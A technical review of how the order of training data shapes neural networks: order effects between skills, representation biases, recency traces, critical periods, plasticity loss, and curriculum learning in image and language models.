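The two-weight example behaves similarly if the angle is zero. The inputs are then identical but the targets are 1 and 0, so no weights can fit both. Blocked training ends at the last target, while evenly interleaved training settles near 0.5. A language model can switch between conventions from one answer to the next instead of averaging them. In a version where one convention added 1 to every answer, 41% of correct answers followed the second convention after shuffled training, compared with 87% after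 blocked training.

When the two skills were algebra and physics, performance on the last-trained skill was almost the same under both arrangements, so different subject matter alone did not produce this effect. The effect of conflicting conventions appeared again when the researchers rebuilt the numeral experiment twice with new random halves. Across the three versions, accuracy in the last-trained convention was 0.099, 0.126 and 0.083 higher under blocked training. A model from another family gave a similar result.

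The researchers constructed all the conflicts that produced the effect, so it is less clear how often such conflicts matter in practice. Two independently labelled public datasets used different conventions for only 9 of 92,359 shared problems. Two datasets made by different processes differed on 1,284 of 65,456, but all of these differences were between exact and decimal forms of the same number, such as 3/4 and 0.75. The study's scoring program accepts either form, so it couldn't detect which form a model tended to give.

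### When the best order does not repeat

Chen and colleagues also compared the two blocked orders. For skills A and B, the order effect is the total accuracy after training on A then B, minus the total after training on B then A. They repeated the experiment at least once for each pair of skills.

| Skills, A and B | Order effect in each repetition |
|---|---|
| Calculus and geometry | +0.0041, +0.0035 |
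| Algebra and calculus | +0.0020, +0.0055 |
| Calculus and combinatorics | −0.0125, −0.0014 |
| Algebra and geometry | −0.0333, −0.0208 |
| Geometry and combinatorics | +0.0091, −0.0083 |
| Algebra and combinatorics | −0.0619, +0.0096, −0.0146 |

The largest effect, for algebra and combinatorics, was unstable when the experiment was repeated. The original result, an average over three seeds, favored teaching combinatorics first and exceeded 0.054, the smallest difference that the researchers expected such a test to detect reliably. The first repetition reversed the sign, and the second gave an effect a quarter of the original size. The effect for geometry and combinatorics also reversed sign. This instability limits any method of predicting the better order, including the commutator score, because the order that measures better may change on a rerun.

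Choosing the best result from many runs makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tries all 24 orders of four skills, with one run each, and the orders are in fact equally good. If single-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.0234, as Chen and colleagues assume, the best and worst orders would still differ by about 0.09 on average. Trying more equally good orders would widen the expected gap.

Repeating the experiment also showed that some pairs are much noisier than others. The researchers estimate that an effect would have to be about 0.031 to be detected reliably for the typical pair, but 0.144 for algebra and combinatorics. A search for the largest effect tends to pick out the noisy pairs. Using several seeds in one experiment didn't capture all of this variation, so the whole comparison has to be repeated to check an apparent largest effect. The researchers estimate that measuring the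 order effect precisely for algebra and combinatorics would take about four repetitions.

The order effect also depends on the length of training. When Chen and colleagues tested models every 13 steps during the second block, the effect for algebra and combinatorics reached +0.112, then −0.116, and later became indistinguishable from noise. The effect changed sign within a run for all four pairs they tracked this way, and each pair had at least one reversal that appeared in every individual seed. Two careful studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of skills by stopping at different points.

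Unequal amounts of data can mislead in a similar way. The original datasets had 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems, so changing the order also changed the length of the final block. When the two sets were equal in size, the ranking of the orders reversed. A gap of several percentage points is therefore weak evidence that one order is better if it comes from a single run of each order, measured at one stopping point, with blocks of different sizes.

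## Traces that training order leaves in the final representation

Accuracy measures only part of data order's effect on a network. Two networks can give the same answer to every test question and still differ in their internal activity, depending on which features they learned first and which examples they saw last.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of a string of bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit, $A$. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

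$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

The remaining bits are noise. Each feature equals 1 in half of the inputs, the two features are independent, and each has its own output. The network computes both outputs linearly from its last hidden layer, so the two features have the same role in that layer.

In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network learned an easy feature almost immediately and a hard one much later. By the end of training, it computed both without error on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

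The easy feature started ahead, and the variance it explained kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. In these runs, the easy bit appeared in four input positions to match the four bits behind the hard feature. With a single copy, the gap between the two features was slightly smaller but otherwise similar.

### Separating learning order from difficulty

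The easy feature is both simpler and learned earlier. To separate the effects of simplicity and learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than when networks learned both features simultaneously, though still large.

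Another part of the gap comes from the many ways to compute a parity. The simplest case is the parity of two bits, called XOR. A layer with two units can prepare it in at least two ways:

| Bits $X, Y$ | XOR | First design: ($X$ or $Y$, $X$ and $Y$) | Second design: ($X$ and not $Y$, $Y$ and not $X$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
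| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A linear readout recovers XOR exactly from either design, by subtracting the second unit from the first in the first design and adding the two units in the second. But when the four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in the units' activity in each design. This is because the first design produces different activity for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second for (0, 1) and (1, 0), although both inputs in each pair have the same XOR. A regression with a separate label for each of the four inputs explains all the variance. A single bit doesn't allow such different designs, because every simple way of representing it is a rescaled copy of the bit.

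The researchers applied the same idea to the 16 patterns of the four parity bits. When the network had learned both features together, counting all the patterns still left a large gap. The gap disappeared only when the network had learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted all 16 patterns, and in some cases the hard feature's bits then had a slight lead. Learning order therefore changes the representation, but the 5% figure also understates how much activity the network devotes to the hard feature.

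### Frequency, architecture and exceptions

In another experiment, a network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The network computed all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to learning order, since the network gets more useful updates for a common feature and learns it sooner.

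Simple arithmetic probably contributes too. If the presence of a feature shifts the activity by a fixed vector $d$, a feature with frequency $p$ contributes a variance of

$$p(1-p)\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature with a frequency of 50% and 0.09 for one with a frequency of 10%, so the more common feature would explain 2.8 times as much variance even if both shifted the activity by the same amount.

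The bias toward easy features appeared with every optimizer the researchers tried, as long as they didn't use dropout, which switches off random units during training. It was stronger in deeper networks and hardly depended on width. When transformers output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more variance. Features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, also explained more variance than features with only two, such as whether the noun is plural.

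One exception arose with moderate dropout, where Adam and several other optimizers produced a slight preference for the hard feature, but only once training had fully converged. The researchers also trained image networks to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, as expected. ResNets, which have connections that skip some layers, represented shape most strongly even though they had learned colour first. When the task had only two labels per feature and the picture contained two irrelevant objects, ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Learning order alone therefore isn't enough to predict which feature will dominate in a given network.

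### Consequences for interpretability

Many methods for studying networks give most weight to whatever varies most. Principal component analysis, for example, ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, the first two components separated inputs only by the easy feature, and the hard feature appeared in the third. Each additional easy feature moved the hard one down by one component. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components of the activity, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. A researcher who plotted only the first two components would see just one of the two features the network computes.

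Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature was very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained on the same hard features sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features. The researchers expect a related bias in sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler parts, because they learn by reconstructing that activity and leaving out a small signal adds little to the error.

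Interventions on the activity confirmed that the network uses the weak signal. Shifting the activity along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than reversing its answers about the easy feature. The imbalance also biased new classifiers trained on the finished representation. When both features predicted the label equally and strongly, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

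### Activity that lines up by training stage

The most recent training leaves a different kind of trace. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, in six stages of five epochs each. Each person appeared in only one stage, under a random alias, so the model couldn't draw on what it already knew about them. Afterwards the researchers asked the model what each alias meant, a question absent from the training data, and recorded the model's activations just before the answer.

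They averaged the activity over the people in each stage, which gave six points $c_1$ to $c_6$, and projected these onto the direction $c_1 - c_6$, averaged over several runs and test questions. The six points fell on a nearly straight line in the order of training. The first and last stages define the direction, so their places at the two ends are weak evidence, but the method does not guarantee the order of the four middle stages. The order was also correct in two further runs that were not used to compute the direction. Even a direction computed from stages 5 and 6 alone put the four earlier stages in order.

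A linear probe could distinguish people in stage 1 from those in stage 6 with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probe's training data. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring stages, especially early ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and, at about 85% accuracy, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Training for one epoch per stage on five times as many distinct examples gave the same result, so the effect didn't depend on repetition.

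The probes fell to chance when the model had seen all six datasets mixed together from the start, so the signal comes from the order of training. The probes could still be detecting something simpler, such as stronger activity or greater confidence on recent material. To test this, the researchers selected probe training data in which two stages matched on six statistics of the activity at once, including its size and maximum. They did the same for seven statistics of the outputs, including measures of confidence. In both cases, only two of the last ten token positions lost more accuracy from matching than from discarding the same amount of data at random. Matching on the variety and uncertainty of the model's longer answers lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence may therefore be part of the signal, but it doesn't account for all of it.

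The signal only roughly tracks recency. Training on one of the datasets again in a seventh stage moved its average to the most recent end, so the signal doesn't record first exposure. But training a stage for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average toward that end. And after 30 further epochs on all six datasets shuffled together, when the model had seen everything equally recently, a probe could still separate stage 1 from stage 6 with about 63% accuracy. The researchers suggest that gradient descent doesn't remove the distinction because it doesn't interfere with the task.

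The trace reflects when a person appeared in training more than when an individual example did. When every person appeared in both training stages but with different questions, probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

A model can learn to report which training stage an alias came from. After a model had been trained in two stages, the researchers fine-tuned it to do this for some of the aliases. It then answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore use this information in its computations, but the result doesn't show that a model does so without such fine-tuning.

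### Strong early features and fresh late memories

Early features can dominate in one set of results while recent material stands out in the other, because a linear probe can detect a feature that explains little of the variance, like colour in the earlier example of circles and squares. The recency signal that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found is similarly weak. The two main directions of difference between the six stage averages accounted for only 1.13% of the variance in the activity. In a two-stage version of the experiment, the first two principal components didn't separate early from late material at all.

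"Early" also means different things in the two experiments. The bit-string network learned the easy feature first but kept training on it to the end, whereas the people in stage 1 did not appear in training after that stage. A general feature, such as the topic of a sentence, is useful in almost every minibatch, but a particular fact may appear only once, and later updates may then weaken what the network learned about it. This explanation combines results from separate networks, and neither experiment measured both effects in the same network.

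Traces of recency also occur in ordinary pretraining. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's predictions on its training texts correlate with the order in which it saw them. In a Pythia model, the order of the data from the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after 70,000 more steps, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$. With 40,000 text samples, even a small effect could produce a p-value that low. In *Hubble* (2025), models memorized inserted passages less well when the passages appeared only early in training.

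*Pythia* (2023) concluded that training order has little influence on memorization in the Pythia models. It counted only passages that a model could continue word for word, so it could miss smaller changes in a passage's probability. A falling learning rate also reduces the advantage of recently seen texts. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that texts leave a weaker immediate trace late in training, when steps are smaller, but that later updates also erase less.

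### Lasting damage from early data

Early data can also reduce a network's final accuracy, even after long training on better data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by blurring all the CIFAR-10 photographs at the start of training, then training each network on sharp photographs for 160 epochs. Networks that had seen blurred images for more than about 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with those trained without blur, and their error rate was up to three times as high. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none late in training. The researchers called this early window a critical period, after similar periods in animal development.

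Whether the harm lasted depended on the kind of data used early in training. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels caused no lasting harm. Pure noise did less damage than blur, probably because a network trained on blurred images learns to classify without fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

To see what had changed inside, the researchers measured how strongly a network's output probabilities $p_w(y\mid x)$ respond to small changes in its weights $w$. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix,

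$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\,\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\rVert^2,$$

computed for the whole network or for one layer. In normal training it rose quickly and then fell, and networks were most vulnerable to blur around the peak. The middle layers normally had the highest values, but after a long period of blur the top layer did. Networks that received sharp images early enough shifted back towards the middle layers, while those that received them later kept the distorted pattern. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without any nonlinearity, where they depend on depth and on the structure of the data.

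Even clean early data can harm a network if there is too little of it. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset until they converged and then on all of it, a procedure called warm starting. The table gives the networks' accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Model and optimizer | All the data from the start | Half the data, then all |
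|---|---|---|
| ResNet, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started ResNets fitted the training data as well as the others but generalized worse. Warm starting did little harm to logistic regression, whose loss is convex. Warm starting changes the composition of the training data as well as its order, because the network sees the first half of the data more often than the second.

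Larger learning rates could close the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh, and the final weights had little correlation with the warm start, so the network had in effect discarded its early training. Ash and Adams got a better result by multiplying all the weights by a number below 1 and adding a little noise before the new data arrived. This keeps much of what the network has learned but lets the new data change it more easily.

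Later work suggests that much of the damage is reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated both experiments with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch. By the time the good data arrived, after 140 epochs of poor data, the rate was 1.4% of its initial value. Resetting it at that point removed the warm-starting gap and most of the gap caused by blur. Achille and colleagues had also found critical periods at a constant learning rate, so the falling rate isn't the whole explanation. Pawlak measured classification performance, so his networks may still have differed internally from those trained on good data throughout.

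There is less evidence on early data in language models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that adding safety data earlier in pretraining made safe and unsafe inputs slightly easier to separate with a linear classifier on the last layer's activations. Some of the models were also trained on more safety data in total, so timing may not be the only cause.

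### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new material after long training, as distinct from forgetting, which concerns old material. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

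At first, more training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually it made every model slower to learn, from the smallest with 5 million parameters to the largest with 314 million, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The researchers restarted the optimizer for each language, so stale momentum can't explain the decline. Larger models held out longer. With $P$ parameters, the decline began after about

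$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times larger thus lasts 6.7 times as long. For a billion parameters the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extends the fit well beyond the largest model tested.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect near that scale. The base model OLMo-1B kept improving as pretraining continued from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored 2–3% worse on several tests. In smaller models, random weight changes of the same size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Fine-tuning therefore causes part of the problem by disrupting existing abilities, apart from any difficulty in learning new ones.

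No one has found a single internal cause of the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units, and whether attention had become too concentrated or too diffuse. All of these changed in some models, but none consistently tracked the decline.

The order of the data affects how much plasticity a network loses. Most earlier experiments switched abruptly between unrelated tasks, for example by giving every image a new random label. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) replaced the sudden switches with small steps, either by blending the old and new tasks or by gradually changing the proportion of examples from each. Networks then kept their plasticity for longer. Liu and Mou argue that after a small change the weights are still close to a good solution, so gradient descent can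 follow that solution as it moves.

Some loss occurs even without sudden switches. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages throughout training, the three models they tested still became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in blocks. Initial performance was measured after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and 40 billion in the blocked one, so the comparison shows only roughly how much the blocks hastened the decline.

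## Easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy ordering

A curriculum changes the training data gradually and on purpose, usually by starting with easy examples and adding harder ones. In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the method its name in machine learning and traced the idea to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments, in which a network learned a simple grammar.

### A curriculum as an algorithm

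A common form of the method needs a difficulty score for each example, a direction, and a pacing function $g(t)$, which sets how many examples are available at step $t$. Training then works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by score, from easiest to hardest or the reverse.
2. At step $t$, take the first $g(t)$ examples in the sorted list.
3. Draw a minibatch at random from these and take a gradient step.

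Researchers call hardest-first ordering an anti-curriculum. *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) compared several pacing functions, and later experiments adopted its approach.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, and the pacing function allows only the first 10,000 for 80% of the run and all of them after that. If the run is as long as 100 ordinary epochs, each of the first 10,000 images appears about 420 times and every other image about 20 times. This curriculum changes the composition of the training data as well as its order. Bengio and colleagues build such a change into their definition. If example $z$ has share $P(z)$ in the full data, its share at stage $\lambda$ of the curriculum is

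$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

The weights $W_\lambda(z)$ lie between 0 and 1, never fall as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, and all equal 1 at the end.

"Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009) describes an experiment in which a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Error was lowest with the latest switch tested, halfway through a maximum of 256 epochs. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone don't explain the gain. But the curriculum also ended on the same kind of shapes used in the test, which may have helped as much as the easy start.

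### Random order as a control

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained over 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) to find out when curricula help. They scored each image by how consistently networks classify it correctly without having trained on it. They combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. They ran each of the 540 combinations with three seeds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

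Unlike ordinary training, the random order uses the same pacing functions as the other two orders. In the example above, 10,000 randomly chosen images would appear 420 times each. This control keeps the small early dataset and its repetition, and removes only the connection with difficulty. Without this control, a benefit from starting with few images would look like a benefit from starting with easy ones.

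In full-length training of about 100 epochs, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders performed almost equally well, and a random order had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10. Many combinations of pacing function and order beat the average of 540 ordinary runs, but the best of many noisy results will usually do so by chance. For a fairer baseline, Wu and colleagues divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group's average. No pacing function or order was significantly better than that baseline.

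Easy-first training helped in short runs of 1,760 steps (about five epochs) and 352 steps (about one epoch), but hardest-first training did not. At 352 steps, the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the easy-first gain there came from starting with a small dataset.

Easy-first order also outperformed the other orders by a large margin when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100. At 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions left out the mislabelled images for the entire run. The random-order control can't separate the benefit of this filtering from an effect of order, because the easy-first run also shows the easy images more often. In experiments on larger photographs of food, easy-first order likewise helped in short runs or with noisy labels, but not in full-length runs with clean labels.

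Whether training starts with easy or hard examples can still affect what a network learns first. In a comparison that used one pacing function, hardest-first training made the network learn difficult images sooner, while easy-first and random orders left the usual learning order largely unchanged. An easy-first curriculum may add little because it resembles the network's implicit curriculum, the order in which it learns examples during ordinary training.

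### Easy examples with fewer distractions

Order can matter more when a network has to learn which inputs are relevant. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, analysed a single-layer "student" that learns from labels produced by a "teacher" network. Half the teacher's weights are zero, so half the inputs don't affect the label. These irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary randomly in hard ones.

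A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its input. Easy examples therefore train the relevant weights without adding noise to the others. The student's accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_r + \Delta\, Q_i)}}\right),$$

where $R$ measures the overlap between the student's relevant weights and the teacher's, and $T$ is the squared size of the teacher's weights. $Q_r$ and $Q_i$ are the squared sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights, and $\Delta$ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs. Suppose $R/\sqrt{TQ_r} = 0.9$. If the irrelevant weights are zero, accuracy is 85.6%. If they are as large as the relevant ones and $\Delta = 1$, it falls to 72.0%.

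When the student used each example only once and the settings suited the order, easy-first training always beat shuffled training. It mainly sped up learning and improved final accuracy only modestly. Hardest-first training was best in some cases with little data and when the initial weights were large. A curriculum did not help if every input was relevant.

The advantage disappeared when the student trained to convergence on each block of stored examples. The loss in this model is convex with a single minimum, so the final weights depend only on the last block. Saglietti and colleagues made order matter again by penalizing movement away from the weights learned in the first block, much as elastic weight consolidation does. Both orders then usually beat ordinary training, and easy-first did better than hard-first.

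They also tested this method on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs placed side by side, where only the left one determined the label. Starting with a faint right-hand photograph and then raising its contrast improved accuracy, particularly when easy examples made up much of the data. The classifier had only one layer, so the test provides little evidence about deep networks.

### How sparse inputs reveal a parity

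Parity functions give a sharper result. If each bit is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of a set $S$ of $k$ bits is their product, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i$. The network must find the $k$ relevant bits among $d$. When both values are equally likely, neither a single bit nor the parity of any wrong set of bits is correlated with the label. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that a learner then has no measure of how close a guess is to the right set.

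Now suppose almost every bit is $+1$. If an input has exactly one $-1$, its label is $-1$ when that bit belongs to $S$ and $+1$ otherwise, so a single example shows whether the bit affects the label. Inputs with few $-1$s are called sparse, and inputs with about as many $-1$s as $+1$s are called dense.

To calculate the average signal, let the bits be independent with mean $\mu$. The label then has mean $\mu^k$. Multiplying the label by a bit in $S$ cancels that bit, because its square is 1, and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Multiplying by a bit outside $S$ gives a product of $k+1$ bits. Subtracting the product of the separate means gives

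$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \chi_S) = \begin{cases}\mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} & \text{if } j \in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k = 5$ and $\mu = 0.98$, each bit has a 1% chance of being $-1$, and the covariance between a relevant bit and the parity label is 0.037. With $\mu = 0$, it is zero. If only 1% of the training inputs are sparse ($\mu = 0.98$) and the rest are dense ($\mu = 0$), shuffling them together shrinks the difference in covariance between relevant and irrelevant bits to 0.00037, while the noise in each minibatch remains.

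Cornacchia and Mossel found that networks trained only on sparse inputs fitted those inputs well but made substantial errors on dense ones. The curriculum therefore trains the network on sparse inputs first, to find the relevant bits, and then on the full data, to learn how those bits combine.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) that a two-layer network can learn a parity with this curriculum in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. If sparse inputs make up less than about $d^{-4}$ of the data and the parity has at least six bits, networks of similar size need on the order of $d^2$ steps with shuffled data. The lower bound assumes some noise in every gradient, and the curriculum in the proof trains one layer at a time. Both methods draw on the same dataset, but the curriculum uses far more of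 the sparse inputs in the same number of steps, so the methods differ in the composition of their training data as well as its order.

Training all layers together, as is usual, gave a similar result in experiments where five of 100 bits were relevant. With a curriculum, the number of training steps did not depend on the share of sparse inputs, while shuffled training took longer as that share fell. The curriculum was harmful when half the inputs were sparse, and it hardly helped with a function that combined a two-bit parity with a six-bit parity.

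Starting with easy examples can even lead a network to learn the wrong feature. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal one parity when an input has few $+1$s and a different parity when it has many. A network trained first on one kind of input then learns nothing about the bits that matter for the other. They proved that, for any fixed number of stages, the curriculum fails on some function of this type.

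### Fine-tuning language models

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) develop a similar theory for language models in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*. They model reasoning as a path through a tree. In this model, reinforcement learning needs exponentially many samples without a curriculum, but only polynomially many if the trainer gradually lengthens the reasoning or removes hints.

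In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found that no data-ordering schedule they tested consistently beat random sampling, either in supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or in reinforcement learning. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, and measured difficulty by the structure of the problem, such as the number of inference steps. They compared five schedules, each with the same number of updates.

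Llama-3.2-1B was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps. Its accuracy on problems with 11 or more steps rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with an easy-to-hard order. The model had solved 95% of one-step problems before this training, so it may have had little left to learn from the easy problems.

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several difficulty measures by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 mathematics problems. The measures included the number of reasoning steps and the perplexity of the model's own answers, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words it produces. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

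| Model | Difficulty measure | Shuffled | Lowest score first | Highest score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | Reasoning steps | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | Perplexity | 53.5% | 56.8% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Reasoning steps | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 60.4% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Reasoning steps | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Perplexity | 62.5% | 65.4% | 60.2% |

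For Gemma and Llama, whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy ordering works better depends on how difficulty is measured and on the test. On the harder MATH problems, putting problems with few reasoning steps first worked best for these two models, whereas shuffling worked best for Mistral. The names of the orderings can also mislead. When Jia and colleagues sorted by the model's confidence, the "reverse" order worked better, but it began with the most confident answers and could equally be called easy first.

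Each test had 512 problems, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Shuffling also adds variation. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) trained on ten small datasets with ten shuffles each and found that performance varied widely from the shuffle alone.

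Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 338,000 long solutions and related texts written by another model. They started each epoch with the hardest texts, meaning those with the highest perplexity under the original model. The original model could already reason well, and training on unfamiliar solutions can disrupt existing abilities. The researchers argue that ending each epoch with more familiar texts helps the model recover those abilities. The finished model reached the gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time also contributed, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

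Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, suggest why the best schedule varies. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three tasks, using an easy-to-hard curriculum, random sampling, and a curriculum in which random examples replaced half of each stage.

| Task | Curriculum | Half random | Fully random |
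|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Artificial mathematics problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Computer code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Their explanation uses the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two difficulty levels. A small step on level $j$ lowers the loss on level $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j$, while the same step on level $i$ itself lowers it by $\eta\, g_i\cdot g_i$. The ratio

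$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}$$

is 1 when training on $j$ helps $i$ as much as direct training does, and negative when it does harm. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles also helped with the easier ones, so a curriculum could end on hard puzzles without much forgetting. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks.

Weak transfer explains why mixing in easier problems helped in mathematics, but it is a weaker explanation for code, where replacing half the examples gained only 0.2 points over the curriculum. A schedule that adjusted the mixture according to measured transfer did best on all three tasks, scoring 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%.

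Difficulty affects learning more directly in reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a problem and learns from the differences in their scores. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. The scores vary most when the model succeeds about half the time, so the most informative problems change as the model improves.

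Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, repeatedly measured success rates on GSM8K during training and used them to select problems. Staying with medium difficulty gave 64.5% accuracy on the test problems. Moving gradually to somewhat harder problems raised this to 65.9%, but going one level further lowered it to 64.1%. These are averages over three seeds, and the best schedule's results had a spread of about 0.8 points.

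## Data order and the learning rate in language-model pretraining

Developers of large language models usually train on most of their text only once, because repeating text wastes computation while fresh text is available. In training with several epochs, an example that arrives at an unhelpful moment comes back in the next epoch, but in single-pass training, a document's direct effect depends on the weights and step size at one point in the run. Later text can overwrite part of that effect.

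### Saving the best text for last

Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining in which the data shift from general web text towards a smaller collection that the developers value more, such as textbooks, mathematics or code. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens of text. They held the learning rate at 0.0005 for most of the run, then lowered it to 1% of that value over the last 400 billion tokens. During this final phase, they substantially raised the share of books, encyclopedias, academic papers and similar material.

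They also added instructions with answers to the final phase, and trained a control model without any such data. The average score on six benchmarks was 64.9 with the instruction data and 50.6 without. Because the control had no instruction data in any phase, this gap comes from the content of the data and doesn't show whether order matters.

Placing good data last gives the model less time to forget it, but the learning rate is usually lowest near the end of training.

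### The learning rate as a weight on each example

With plain gradient descent, the final weights are

$$w_T = w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\, g_t,$$

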